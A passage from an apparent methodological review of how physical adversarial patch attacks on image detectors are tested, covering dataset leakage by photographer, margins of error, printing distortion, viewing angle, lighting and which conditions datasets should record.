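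Patches photographed by the same person can be compared more fairly, because the phone and the habits are the same, but each person photographed only three. Random assignment also protects averages over many patches from bias due to the photographer, since people who liked to stand close were no more likely to receive circles than squares. But these averages are less precise than the number of photographs implies. For example, the gap between circular and square Faster R-CNN patches was measured with only ten patches of each shape, photographed by at most ten people per shape.

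In a crossed design, several people photograph each patch and each person photographs several patches. If a patch works well for everyone who photographs it, the reason is probably its pattern. If one person's pictures produce high success rates for every patch, the reason is probably how that person takes pictures. A crossed design doesn't require more photographs. With three people per patch, APRICOT would have had 180 pairings of person and patch instead of 60, and its 1,011 photographs would have provided five or six for each. The extra work is mostly in organisation, because each volunteer would have handled nine patches instead of three, and the team would have had to pass the patches around or print extra copies, which might differ slightly.

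A crossed design also makes the data harder to split. If a team holds back a fifth of the people and a fifth of the patches, only 4% of the pairings combine a new person with a new patch. Another 64% combine a familiar person with a familiar patch and can go into the development set. The remaining 32% combine a new person with a familiar patch, or a familiar person with a new patch. These would cause overlap in either set, but they could serve as separate tests of new people or new patches.

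A team could avoid the waste by dividing the people and patches into blocks. For example, 20 people and 60 patches would make five blocks of four people and twelve patches, with everyone photographing all the patches in their own block. Each block could then go entirely into development or testing. With about 1,000 photographs in total, each person would photograph each patch in their block about four times.

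### Wearers and places

When an attack is printed on clothing, the wearer is another source of leakage. For *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) printed nine adversarial patterns on T-shirts and photographed them with the help of 20 participants. Their dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, has 1,131 images from locations including a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The team refined its attack several times during the six months of collection and labelling, so shirts from different months may also come from different versions of the attack.

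Wang and colleagues offer the images for training or testing defences but do not divide them into training and test sets. They describe labels for the positions of people and patches, but none for who is wearing a shirt or who took the picture. Each shirt appears in about 126 images on average, so a random split would almost certainly put all nine patterns in both sets. Testing on that split would resemble the seen-patch test in *The Unseen Adversaries*, and a defence could do well by memorising the nine patterns.

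Splitting by shirt is possible, but a test set with three of the nine shirts would cover only three patterns. Splitting by wearer is harder because some photographs show groups of two to more than ten people, and everyone who appears together would have to go on the same side of the split. Groups that share a member would also have to stay together, so a few shared members could join most of the 20 participants into one unit. The alternative is to discard group photographs that include people from both sides. A team that wants to split by wearer should therefore plan its groups before taking the pictures.

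The test data should differ from the training data in whatever will be new when someone uses the method. A fixed camera in one shop always records the same background, so developers of a defence for that camera can reasonably test it in the same place, but with new visitors and new patches. A defence that others will install elsewhere also needs to be tested in new places.

The same reasoning applies to attacks. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, assume an attacker who wants to hide cars from an overhead camera at one chosen location. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone, then optimised patches for each place using 780 of the street images and 500 of the car park images. They printed the patches, put them on or around cars and filmed the same places again. This is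 a fair test for an attacker who can study the location beforehand, but it gives no evidence of how well the patches would work elsewhere.

The 7,351 frames in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) appear to be these same recordings. The paper credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the frame totals and all eleven reported ratios match. Its physical results therefore do not appear to be independent confirmation of Du and colleagues' findings.

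The 7,351 frames make less than five minutes of video at 25 frames a second. Only 5,783 show patches, and the rest are clean recordings for comparison. Consecutive frames are nearly identical.

Du and colleagues measure each attack by dividing a car's average detection score with the patch by its average score without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. For roof patches in the car park, the ratios were 0.509 for a grey car, 0.208 for a blue one and 0.746 for a white one. The patches lowered the scores of all three cars. If the cars are treated as a random sample, the average ratio is 0.49, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.67. That interval extends past 1, so three cars are too few to estimate the average effect on other cars. The blue car was also the only one in shade, so its lower ratio could come from the car, the light or both.

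Using only two sites leaves the same kind of uncertainty about the effect of location. The white car, parked in the sun with a roof patch, had a ratio of 0.285 in the side street and 0.746 in the car park. The background, camera height and patch design all changed between the sites, so any of them could explain the difference. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer* acknowledges that it covers few vehicles and environments.

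### How much is one photographer's work worth?

The usual way to adjust for related photographs is the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. If each of the photographers took $m$ pictures, the design effect $D$ and the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ are

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of photographs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two photographs by the same person. If $\rho$ is 0, an attack's success in one photograph gives no information about that person's other photographs, so every photograph counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, all of one person's photographs give the same result, so together they count as one.

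APRICOT's test set has 873 photographs by what are probably 18 people, or 48.5 each. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1+47.5\times0.1=5.75$ and the effective sample size is about 152. For a success rate $p$, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

For example, Faster R-CNN's untargeted rate over all 1,011 photographs is 0.38. A method with this rate on the test set would have a margin of about 7.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if all 873 photographs were treated as independent.

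The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, since Braunegg and colleagues do not report one. It would mean that individual photographers' true success rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. That seems plausible because the rates depend strongly on patch size and the volunteers chose their distance freely. The next table gives the results for other correlations.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin, in points |
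|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 873 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.95 | 448 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.38 | 259 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 5.75 | 152 | 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 10.50 | 83 | 10.4 |
| 0.30 | 15.25 | 57 | 12.6 |

Because each photographer contributes so many pictures, even a correlation of 0.02 between pictures by the same person, which would be hard to notice in the data, almost halves the effective sample size.

Using a single correlation is a simplification, because two photographs by the same person are probably more alike when they show the same patch. Each kind of pair can instead have its own correlation. For the average photograph in the test set, the same person took about 15 others of the same patch and 32 of their other two patches. If the correlation is 0.2 within a patch and 0.05 between one person's patches, the design effect is about $1+15.2\times0.2+32.3\times0.05=5.65$, nearly the same as before.

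A controlled experiment in *Accuracy on the Line* demonstrates the problem. The researchers built a test set of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller set of airplane and cat pictures. They did this for two related collections and checked how well models' accuracy on one predicted their accuracy on the other. The relationship was poor with one or two original pictures per class and much closer with 100 or 500, although the test sets stayed the same size. Repetition in the training data did much less harm.

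The formula implies that recruiting more photographers is better than asking the same ones for more pictures. The table below compares several plans, again for a rate of 0.38 and a correlation of 0.1. The first row uses the size of APRICOT's development set, and the second uses the size of its test set.

| People | Photographs each | Total | Effective sample size | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
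| 2 | 69 | 138 | 18 | 22.6 |
| 18 | 48.5 | 873 | 152 | 7.7 |
| 18 | 485 | 8,730 | 177 | 7.2 |
| 69 | 10 | 690 | 363 | 5.0 |
| 87 | 10 | 870 | 458 | 4.4 |
| 166 | 10 | 1,660 | 874 | 3.2 |

Ten times as many photographs by the same 18 people would reduce the margin by only half a point, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by the correlation, which is 180 here. The same assumed correlation gives a ceiling of 90 for SCAM, a later dataset of photographed text attacks with nine contributors. Having 87 people take ten pictures each would reduce the margin to 4.4 points with about as many photographs as APRICOT's test set has.

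The first row is optimistic, because the formula for the margin is unreliable with only two people. The development set is fine for choosing a threshold or finding bugs. But the published scores for SAC and PAD on this set probably come from two people's photographs, and they give little idea of how well either defence would work on photographs by other people.

### Resampling by photographer

The design effect requires an assumed correlation, but a researcher with access to the individual results can estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling, also known as bootstrapping. The ordinary version draws photographs at random with replacement, which treats them as independent and gives intervals that are too narrow. The grouped version draws photographers:

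1. List the photographers in the test set, for example 18.
2. Draw 18 names at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Take all the photographs by each person drawn, and include them twice if the name came up twice.
4. Calculate the success rate for this new set.
5. Repeat the process several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

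If some photographers have much higher rates than others, the result will change noticeably depending on which photographers are drawn, and the interval will be wide. The method doesn't require anyone to specify a correlation. It also works with unequal numbers of photographs, which matters for APRICOT because some patches have four times as many as others.

It works less well with few photographers. With 18, the interval will usually be a little too narrow. With two, there are only three possible sets (the first person twice, the second person twice, or one of each), so the interval runs from one person's rate to the other's.

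To compare two defences on the same photographs, the researcher should score both on every resampled set and record the difference. Some photographers' pictures are hard for both defences, and this shared difficulty largely cancels out in the difference. A difference of three points can therefore be well supported even if each score has a margin of error of seven, as long as the same defence does better for most photographers. If the advantage comes from only two or three photographers' pictures, the interval for the difference will probably include zero.

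APRICOT has no photographer labels, but its users can resample whole patches instead. This accounts for the similarity between photographs of one patch but ignores any similarity across a person's three patches. With the correlations of 0.2 and 0.05 used above, resampling by patch would give a margin of about 6.5 points instead of the correct 7.6. That is still much closer than the 3.2 points from treating every photograph as independent.

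## Which conditions should be recorded, including distortion from printing?

When a printed patch fails to fool a model, the cause may be the ink, a bend in the card, the distance or the light, and the photograph alone is often not enough to identify it. APRICOT's annotations, for example, contain no measurement of the printed colours, the distance or the light.

### What a printer changes

Screens mix coloured light and printers mix ink, so many vivid screen colours have no printed equivalent. A printer's gamut is the range of colours it can produce on a given paper. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured one by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable.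 For one colour in twenty, the difference was 24.9 or more. Average chroma, or distance from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7.

Those numbers apply to one printer and one type of paper. Ordinary paper absorbs ink and dulls it, and *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports using photo paper to keep the colours closer to the digital version. A glossy surface can reflect a lamp as a white spot that hides part of the pattern from some viewing positions. APRICOT's matte card largely avoids this. Ink also fades in sunlight, so a patch that has been outdoors for months may differ from a fresh print.

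The printed size determines how much of the pattern's detail the camera can record. Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of pattern pixels that fall within one image pixel as

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of pattern pixels along one side, $s$ is the length of that side in metres and $g$ is the length in the scene that one image pixel covers. Their pattern has 256 pixels along a 2-metre side, and each pixel of their simulated aerial images covers 5.6 cm. About seven pattern pixels therefore fall within each image pixel, and the camera averages them. Without the printed size, nobody can do this calculation.

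### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score, a penalty for unprintable colours, for an attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. At least two versions are now in use:

$$\text{NPS}_{\text{nearest}}=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{pixels}}\ \min_{q\in Q}\lVert c-q\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{NPS}_{\text{product}}=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{colours}}\ \prod_{q\in Q}\lvert c-q\rvert$$

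$Q$ is a list of printable colours, $q$ is one of them and $c$ is a colour in the pattern. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives the version on the left, which adds up every pixel's squared distance to the nearest printable colour. Eykholt and colleagues used the version on the right for their 2017 stop-sign attack. For each distinct colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to all the printable colours, and it counts each colour once, however much of the pattern that colour fills. Both versions are zero when every colour in the pattern is on the list.

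Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. Summing over pixels gives a pattern of 300 by 300 pixels a score 3.5 times as high as one of 160 by 160 with the same average error. Because the score also multiplies colour distances, and most distances are below 1 when colour values run from 0 to 1, adding colours to the list usually lowers the score even if the new colours are no closer to the pattern's colours than those already listed.

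A score of zero also doesn't guarantee an accurate print. Shrestha and colleagues point out that researchers usually calculate it from a fixed list of colours rather than from measurements of their own printer. Even with the right list, the score only shows whether the printer can produce a colour, not whether it will when a file specifies that colour. The score also doesn't account for paper, gloss, blur, bending or light.

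A patch optimised with a non-printability score may never have been printed. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, include a non-printability term when they optimise patches against eleven models, but insert all the patches digitally. They state this and explain that "physical" refers to the kind of attacker they have in mind. A dataset should therefore have separate records of whether the patch was printed and whether the optimisation included a printability term.

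*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) discusses printed patches that never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign to 0.5. It argues that restricting the attacker to printable colours weakened the attack, but the printing itself could also have caused the low scores.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the assumption with two patches that shared all seventeen recorded optimisation settings and differed only in their available colours. One could use an evenly spaced set of digital colours, while the other was limited to colours measured from the printed chart. They optimised each patch three times from different random starting points and inserted the resulting patches into rendered aerial images. To isolate the effect of the pattern, they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary design of the same size from each patch's success rate.

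The printable colours gave higher success on three of six segmentation models (which label every pixel of an image), by 12.0 percentage points on one and 4.1 on another. The digital colours worked better on a segmentation model that takes text prompts and on two of four detectors, although neither patch had much effect on any detector. In a single run of each patch, the printable colours had done better on all six segmentation models, so relying on one run would have been misleading.

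Further tests compared sets of colours that differed in hue but had the same number of colours, lightness and chroma. The attack's net success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across these sets. Describing a print as "less saturated" therefore leaves out the effect of hue, so a dataset should include the measured colours.

### How much does printing alone change the result?

Few experiments isolate printing from what happens afterwards. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) come close in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* because they used a flatbed scanner, which keeps the distance, angle and light almost constant. They attacked a model that identifies which printer produced a page. They altered 20 scanned pages digitally, reprinted them on glossy paper with the same printer and scanned them again. The model classified 1,620 small squares from these pages, and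 the success rates below cover the 1,415 it had identified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Strength setting | Success before printing | Success after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack | 0.03 | 100% | 27.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 0.15 | 96.4% | 75.3% |
| Same, with EOT and simulated printing | 0.40 | 100% | 85.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.10 | 100% | 22.8% |
| Same, with EOT | 0.15 | 96.7% | 64.9% |
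| Same, with EOT and simulated printing | 0.40 | 100% | 79.9% |

Printing and scanning destroyed about three quarters of the successes of the two basic attacks. The improvement in the other rows is harder to interpret, because Purnekar and colleagues also made the attacks much stronger, and stronger changes survive printing better whatever the method. The model's task is to recognise the printer, and reprinting a page adds back the texture it uses to do so, so the loss is probably greater than for a model that recognises objects. These attacks also differ from patches, which have bold colours in one place, because they change whole pages slightly.

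*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) only simulates colour error from printing, by adding random noise in proportion to each pixel's original value. With 20% noise, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 83.3% for a full-brightness patch and from 74.2% to 27.3% for the darkest patch tested. Dark patches may well be more fragile, but the simulation probably understates the effect of a real printer, because random errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel out when the image shrinks, while a printer shifts every area of the same colour in the same direction.

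Some measures of print error are of little use for judging its likely effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between three digital patches and their prints, even on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. If any difference counts, that figure will be close to 100% for almost any print, good or bad. *DOEPatch* (2023) compares how often each hue occurs in a digital patch and in a photograph of the patch on a T-shirt. That comparison is more informative, but it ignores brightness, saturation and where each colour appears. A median colour difference like the one Shrestha and colleagues report is easier to interpret.

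Their own test with real prints was too small to settle how much success survives printing. They stuck scaled-down prints on die-cast model vehicles, photographed them and recorded no successful attacks. For zero successes in $n$ trials, the highest success rate compatible with the result at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

The reported upper bound of 13.3% corresponds, at the 95% level, to no successes in 21 trials. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the result is compatible both with complete failure and with no loss relative to simulation.

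### Bent card and creased cloth

Braunegg and colleagues labelled about a quarter of APRICOT's photographs as showing a warped patch, meaning that the card was not flat. According to their documentation, they added this yes/no label so that they could measure the effect of warping later. Their paper breaks down success rates by size, shape and angle, but not by warping.

A yes/no label for warping groups together very different amounts of bending. Suppose a 25 cm patch curves smoothly so that its outer edges tilt by 5 degrees. Its middle then stands about 0.6 cm above its edges, and the pattern at the edges looks 0.4% narrower to a camera straight in front. If the edges tilt by 30 degrees, the height is about 3.3 cm and the narrowing is 13%. Both patches count as warped, although the first bend is unlikely to matter. If only strong bends have an effect, including slight bends in the same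 group will make that effect look smaller. The photographer could measure the height of the bend with a ruler in seconds and also note its direction.

Cloth is harder to describe because its shape changes as the wearer moves. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *DAP*, optimised a T-shirt patch with simulated creases. For each crease, they choose a point $(x_0,y_0)$ and a direction, then shift the patch's pixels in that direction. They multiply the shift at each pixel by

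$$1-\frac{\sin^2\theta\,\big[(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2\big]}{w^2+h^2}$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the patch's width and height, and $\theta$ is the angle between the crease and a line from the chosen point to the pixel. The top of the fraction is the squared distance from the pixel to the crease line, so pixels on the line move furthest. But the shift decreases very slowly. On a square patch, a pixel a quarter of the patch's width away from the crease still moves 97% as far as one on it. The formula therefore describes a gentle, broad distortion, whereas a real fold can hide a whole strip of the pattern.

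Guesmi and colleagues report 82.28% success in digital tests on the detector YOLOv7 and 65% in physical tests on YOLOv3-tiny. Because the detectors differ, the gap does not measure the effect of printing or creasing. To measure creasing, one could photograph the same shirt stretched flat on a board and then worn, with the same camera, light and detector. The print would be identical, though the wearer's body would still change the background and the patch's overall curve.

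### A fuller record of the print

An incomplete record can also make an attack impossible to reproduce. *Area is all you need* (2023) set out to retest three published clothing attacks, printing each pattern from a zoomed-in screenshot of the figure in its paper. On one shirt, the printed pattern measured 38 by 20 cm and looked smaller than the original. If such a copy performs worse than its paper claims, the reason may be the attack, the screenshot or the size. Recording the original pattern's printed size and sharing its file would rule out the last two.

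Dataset makers should also record the printer model, ink type, paper and date. Changing the printer software's settings for paper type, print quality or colour management can alter the printed colours. A screenshot is enough to record these settings. If the team prints a patch more than once, each copy needs its own identifier.

Two colour measurements separate the printer's errors from those of the camera and the light. A flatbed scan of the print, made at a known resolution and saved without lossy compression, shows how it differs from the digital file. Scanning a reference chart with known colours can help correct the scanner's own errors. A photograph of the same chart in the scene shows how the camera and light change its colours.

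*TRAP* (2026), which describes an attack on robot-control models, uses a simpler method. The researchers photograph a printed colour board under real conditions and train a small neural network to predict the photographed colours from the digital ones. This suits an attacker, who only needs to know what the camera will record. It is less useful for a dataset because the learned mapping combines the effects of the printer, lamp and camera, which may all differ in another room.

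The chart should not appear in the test photographs, because it is colourful and highly textured, and Braunegg and colleagues found that such objects often caused false alarms in their patch detectors. One separate picture with the chart at each location is enough if the light stays the same.

### Distance and viewing angle

APRICOT's volunteers did not measure the viewing angle, so three annotators later judged it from each photograph as near head-on (under 5 degrees), angled (5 to 45) or severely angled (over 45). All three agreed on about 70% of the photographs. For the rest, Braunegg and colleagues used the majority answer, except for one photograph that received three different answers, which they left out of the analysis.

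If nearly all the other photographs had two matching answers, any two annotators agreed about 80% of the time. Random answers with the same class sizes would have agreed about 51% of the time, so the labels are informative but far from exact. The 5-degree boundary may be part of the problem. When a flat circle is viewed from a distance, its apparent width is multiplied by the cosine of the viewing angle, which is 0.996 at 5 degrees. A circle 490 pixels across, typical for APRICOT, would look about two pixels narrower, which is too small a difference to see by eye.

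The next table gives the success rates for each detector on the patches made for it.

| Detector and its own patches | Angle class | Photographs | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Near head-on | 126 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN | Angled | 209 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN | Severely angled | 9 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| SSD | Near head-on | 141 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| SSD | Angled | 188 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
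| SSD | Severely angled | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RetinaNet | Near head-on | 127 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| RetinaNet | Angled | 204 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | Severely angled | 5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that targeted success decreases at more extreme angles, while severely angled patches cause the most untargeted errors "by a large margin". Only 15 photographs, or 1.5%, are severely angled, which is too few to support either conclusion. Faster R-CNN's untargeted success rate of 78% at severe angles comes from seven successes in nine photographs. Even if these photographs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 97%, which includes the head-on rate of 42%. Zero targeted successes in nine photographs is compatible with a true rate as high as 34%. Between the two larger angle classes, the only sizeable drop in targeted success is Faster R-CNN's, from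 21% to 16%, which could easily be chance.

If the untargeted effect is real, the card's outline may again explain it better than the pattern does. The detectors labeled severely angled patches as surfboards and laptops, among other things, and a disc seen from the side is long and thin.

The annotators also judged only the size of the angle, not its direction. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, turned printed patches by measured amounts in front of a fixed camera. One patch was designed to hide a cup from the detector YOLOv5. The detector's confidence in the cup averaged 0.78 without the patch and was 0 with the patch facing the camera. When they turned the patch 60 degrees one way about the vertical axis, confidence rose to 0.66, but at 60 degrees the other way it was 0.14. APRICOT's scheme would count both views as severely angled. Reflected light or a slight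 shift in the patch's position could explain the difference in confidence.

The axis of rotation matters as well. Another of their patches, designed to suppress detections across the whole scene, still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees sideways or up and down, but stopped working when rotated by more than 20 degrees in its own plane. This happened even though the software that generated the patch had included rotation in its simulated transformations, so testing is needed even when the attacker's settings are known. The settings are still worth recording. In the simulations of *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021), the better patches optimised without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright, but their success rate fell as soon as they were rotated.

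Researchers can often recover distance after the event. Shrestha and colleagues had planned to use a printed frame of markers to work out the camera's position, but they put the frame back together wrongly and the markers became useless. They calculated the distance from the known length of the vehicle instead:

$$d=\frac{fL}{L_{\text{px}}}$$

Here $L$ is the object's real length, $L_{\text{px}}$ is its length in the image in pixels, and $f$ is the focal length converted to pixels. Cameras usually store the focal length in the photo file's EXIF metadata. An APRICOT square is 25.4 cm wide and typically spans about 490 pixels in the image. If the focal length is 3,000 pixels, a reasonable guess for a 12-megapixel phone, the photographer stood about 1.6 metres away.

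A circular patch looks narrower when photographed at an angle, so the amount of narrowing also gives the viewing angle. The hand-drawn outlines that Liu and colleagues later added to APRICOT would allow this calculation for half of its patches. If an outline is accurate to five pixels in 490, an estimate of 45 degrees would be off by less than one degree, but any angle up to about 8 degrees could be mistaken for head-on. The method also assumes that the card is flat, so it would fail for some of the warped patches. For new photographs, it is simpler to measure the distance and angle with a tape measure and an angle gauge.

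### Fixed positions and drive-by video

Eykholt and colleagues proposed a more controlled procedure in 2017, with two stages. In the first, the camera stands at a set of fixed distances and angles from a road sign, at roughly constant height, and takes a clean and an attacked picture from each position. They define the success rate as

$$\frac{\sum_{d,g}\mathbb{1}\big[f(A(c^{d,g}))=y^*\ \text{and}\ f(c^{d,g})=y\big]}{\sum_{d,g}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c^{d,g})=y\big]}$$

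where $c^{d,g}$ is the clean picture from distance $d$ and angle $g$, $A(c^{d,g})$ is the attacked one, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ is the attacker's target. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A position counts only if the classifier recognises the clean sign from there.

The attack on a right-turn sign reached its target in 11 of 15 positions, or 73.33%. In the other four, the classifier still gave a wrong answer, usually a different warning sign. The other results for road signs in this stage, 66.67%, 80% and 100%, would also fit 15 positions. One position changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little. This design improves on APRICOT by testing every attack from the same views, and a reader can see exactly where each attack failed.

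In the second stage, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed while driving straight towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away, at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame and found no significant change when they used every fifteenth. They also filmed two approaches to an unaltered sign, which the classifier recognised in every sampled frame.

This stage is closer to the intended use, but the success rate depends on how the driver drove. At 20 miles per hour and 30 frames per second, sampling every tenth frame gives images about 3 metres apart, so three or four come from the last 10 metres. At 5 miles per hour, 13 come from that distance. Slow driving near the sign gives extra weight to the closest views. If the team records the distance for each frame, it can weight each stretch of road equally or report results for each stretch separately.

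How images are cropped also affects the results. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each sign by hand to match the pictures used to design the attack. With these crops, their abstract-art stickers achieved targeted success rates of 100% on one classifier and 80% on the other in stationary tests. With partly random crops, the rates averaged 70% and 60%. A dataset should therefore include the original photograph and the coordinates of every crop.

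Teams still vary distance and angle in printed tests. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for patches around the edges of traffic signs. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lamps to daylight.

### Light, camera, motion and occlusion

Schack and colleagues varied the light over a fixed indoor scene, using patches on ordinary paper and a webcam with a fixed exposure time, and repeated the tests with a second camera. As they brightened the room from 4 to 61 lux, the printed patch worked until parts of the image turned white and lost detail. The detector then did as well as it had without any patch. Brightening a digital version of the patch had no such effect.

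A light meter reading alone would not have predicted this loss of detail, because a shorter exposure would have kept the detail at the same room brightness. The meter's readings also didn't match the brightness the researchers calculated from the images, so they had to rescale them. A useful record needs the light level at the patch and the camera's exposure time, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting). The camera settings are usually in the EXIF data. Phones also sharpen images and set exposure automatically, so a bright patch can change the exposure of the whole picture.

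The printed patch also failed under coloured lamps with hues from blue to magenta, while shifting the hue digitally disturbed it only slightly, and in a different range. Schack and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the digital adjustments that best matched each lamp setting. In one comparison, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the matched digital one, so the digital version made the patch look much more harmful than it was. Their headline figure of a 64% discrepancy comes from this comparison. It covers one scene, and they trained the network on only 23 images, so it is better evidence that digital recolouring can mislead than of how large the error usually is. REAP's simpler lighting model has the same problem.

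Motion blurs the pattern by a distance equal to the patch's sideways speed multiplied by the exposure time. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second and an exposure of 1/50 second, the blur is 28 mm. The *DOEPatch* design has 300 pixels across 30 cm of T-shirt, so this blur would span 28 pattern pixels. The camera's distance doesn't change the length of the blur on the shirt. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but requires more light or a more sensitive camera setting, which adds noise.

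Occlusion means something in front of the patch hides part of it. A single label for it has the same weakness as APRICOT's warp label, since a finger over one corner and a lamp post across the middle would count equally. Shrestha and colleagues instead record each vehicle's visible area in their rendered images as a fraction of the area that would be visible without obstruction. They mark a vehicle as "ignored" if less than a quarter of it is visible, but keep it in the dataset so others can choose a different limit. In real photographs, an annotator can outline the visible part of a patch and estimate the full outline from its known shape.

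### How natural does the attack look?

Papers on physical attacks often claim that people would not notice the patterns. Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 20 such papers in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* and found that 11 had no experiment to support the claim. They built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset to measure how natural attacks look. PAN has 2,688 images of cars rendered in CARLA. The cars are plain, have ordinary decorative paint or carry one of five published attacks, and each version appears in the same 384 combinations of background, light, distance and viewing angle.

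The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, which gave about 15 ratings per image before quality checks.

Plain cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. Most of that gap probably comes from having any decoration at all, because cars with ordinary decorative paint averaged only 2.85. A comparison with plain cars alone would have made that effect look like a result of the attack.

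Cars were also rated more natural from further away and in brighter light, and choosing the best conditions raised the score by up to 34.73%. The UPC attack scored higher than the AdvCam attack overall, but lower at 10 metres and at some viewing angles, so researchers could make either attack look better by choosing the picture.

A patch may look natural from a distance but fool the model only up close, where it is obvious. Separate measurements of naturalness and success can hide this, so researchers who claim both need naturalness ratings of the same photographs on which they measured success. Li and colleagues used simulated cars and mostly young raters, so their scores can't replace ratings of printed patches in real streets, but their procedure would work for those too.

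### A table of fields

A team needs to fill in most print fields only once per print, which would have meant 60 times for APRICOT. The camera records several others automatically, and they stay available if nobody strips the EXIF data before release, though the team may need to remove any location data for privacy. Distance, angle and light take the most work because someone has to measure them for each photograph or fixed position.

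| Field | How to obtain it | Analysis that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern file: the exact digital image | Save the original, with an identifier for each printed copy | Reprinting the attack; measuring print errors |
| Attack settings: the model attacked and the simulated sizes, rotations and lighting | Export from the optimisation code | Checking whether a failure lies outside the conditions the attacker planned for |
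| Printer, ink and software settings | Note the models and take a screenshot of the settings | Comparing printers; repeating the print |
| Paper or cloth, finish and print date | Note when printing | Separating the effects of gloss and fading |
| Printed size | Measure the finished print with a ruler | Calculating distance and visible detail; copying the attack at the right scale |
| Flat scan of the print | Scan at a known resolution without lossy compression | Separating printing errors from those of the camera and light |
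| Colour chart in the scene | Take one picture per location and lighting, then remove the chart | Separating the colour of the light from the colour of the print |
| Bending or creasing | Measure the height and direction of a bend; photograph cloth flat and worn | Estimating how success changes with the amount of distortion |
| Distance | Use a tape measure, or calculate from printed size and focal length | Comparing attacks at equal distance; weighting video frames |
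| Viewing angle, with axis and direction | Use an angle gauge, or calculate from the patch's outline | Finding where an attack stops working; detecting differences between left and right |
| Light level and source | Use a light meter at the patch and note the type of lamp or weather | Separating the effect of dim or coloured light from that of distance or angle |
| Exposure time, aperture and ISO | Keep the EXIF data | Explaining overexposure and noise |
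| Visible share of the patch | Outline the visible part and divide by the full area | Separating hidden patches from ineffective ones |
| Speed of the patch or camera | Measure it, or estimate it from video | Calculating motion blur |
| Camera, processing and crops | Keep the original file, and log every resize and crop | Comparing cameras; recreating the model's exact input |
| Photographer, place and session | Assign a code to each | Splitting the data without leakage; calculating honest margins of error |
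| Naturalness ratings | Ask several people to rate the test photographs, and keep the individual scores | Testing a claim that the attack is both effective and inconspicuous |

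## How can each attacked photograph be matched with a clean one?

To tell whether a patch changed a model's output, a tester needs a clean counterpart, which is an image of the same scene without the adversarial pattern. If that image is missing, even a complete record of the print, the distance and the light can't show whether a detector that reports a laptop on top of the patch would have reported one there anyway.

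Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of clean photographs and 50% of attacked ones. If the photographs come from two separate collections, part of the 30-point gap may be due to one collection being harder. Even if both are equally hard, the totals aren't enough to work out how many scenes the attack affected. It could have caused errors on 30% of scenes and corrected none, or caused errors on 50% and corrected errors on 20%.

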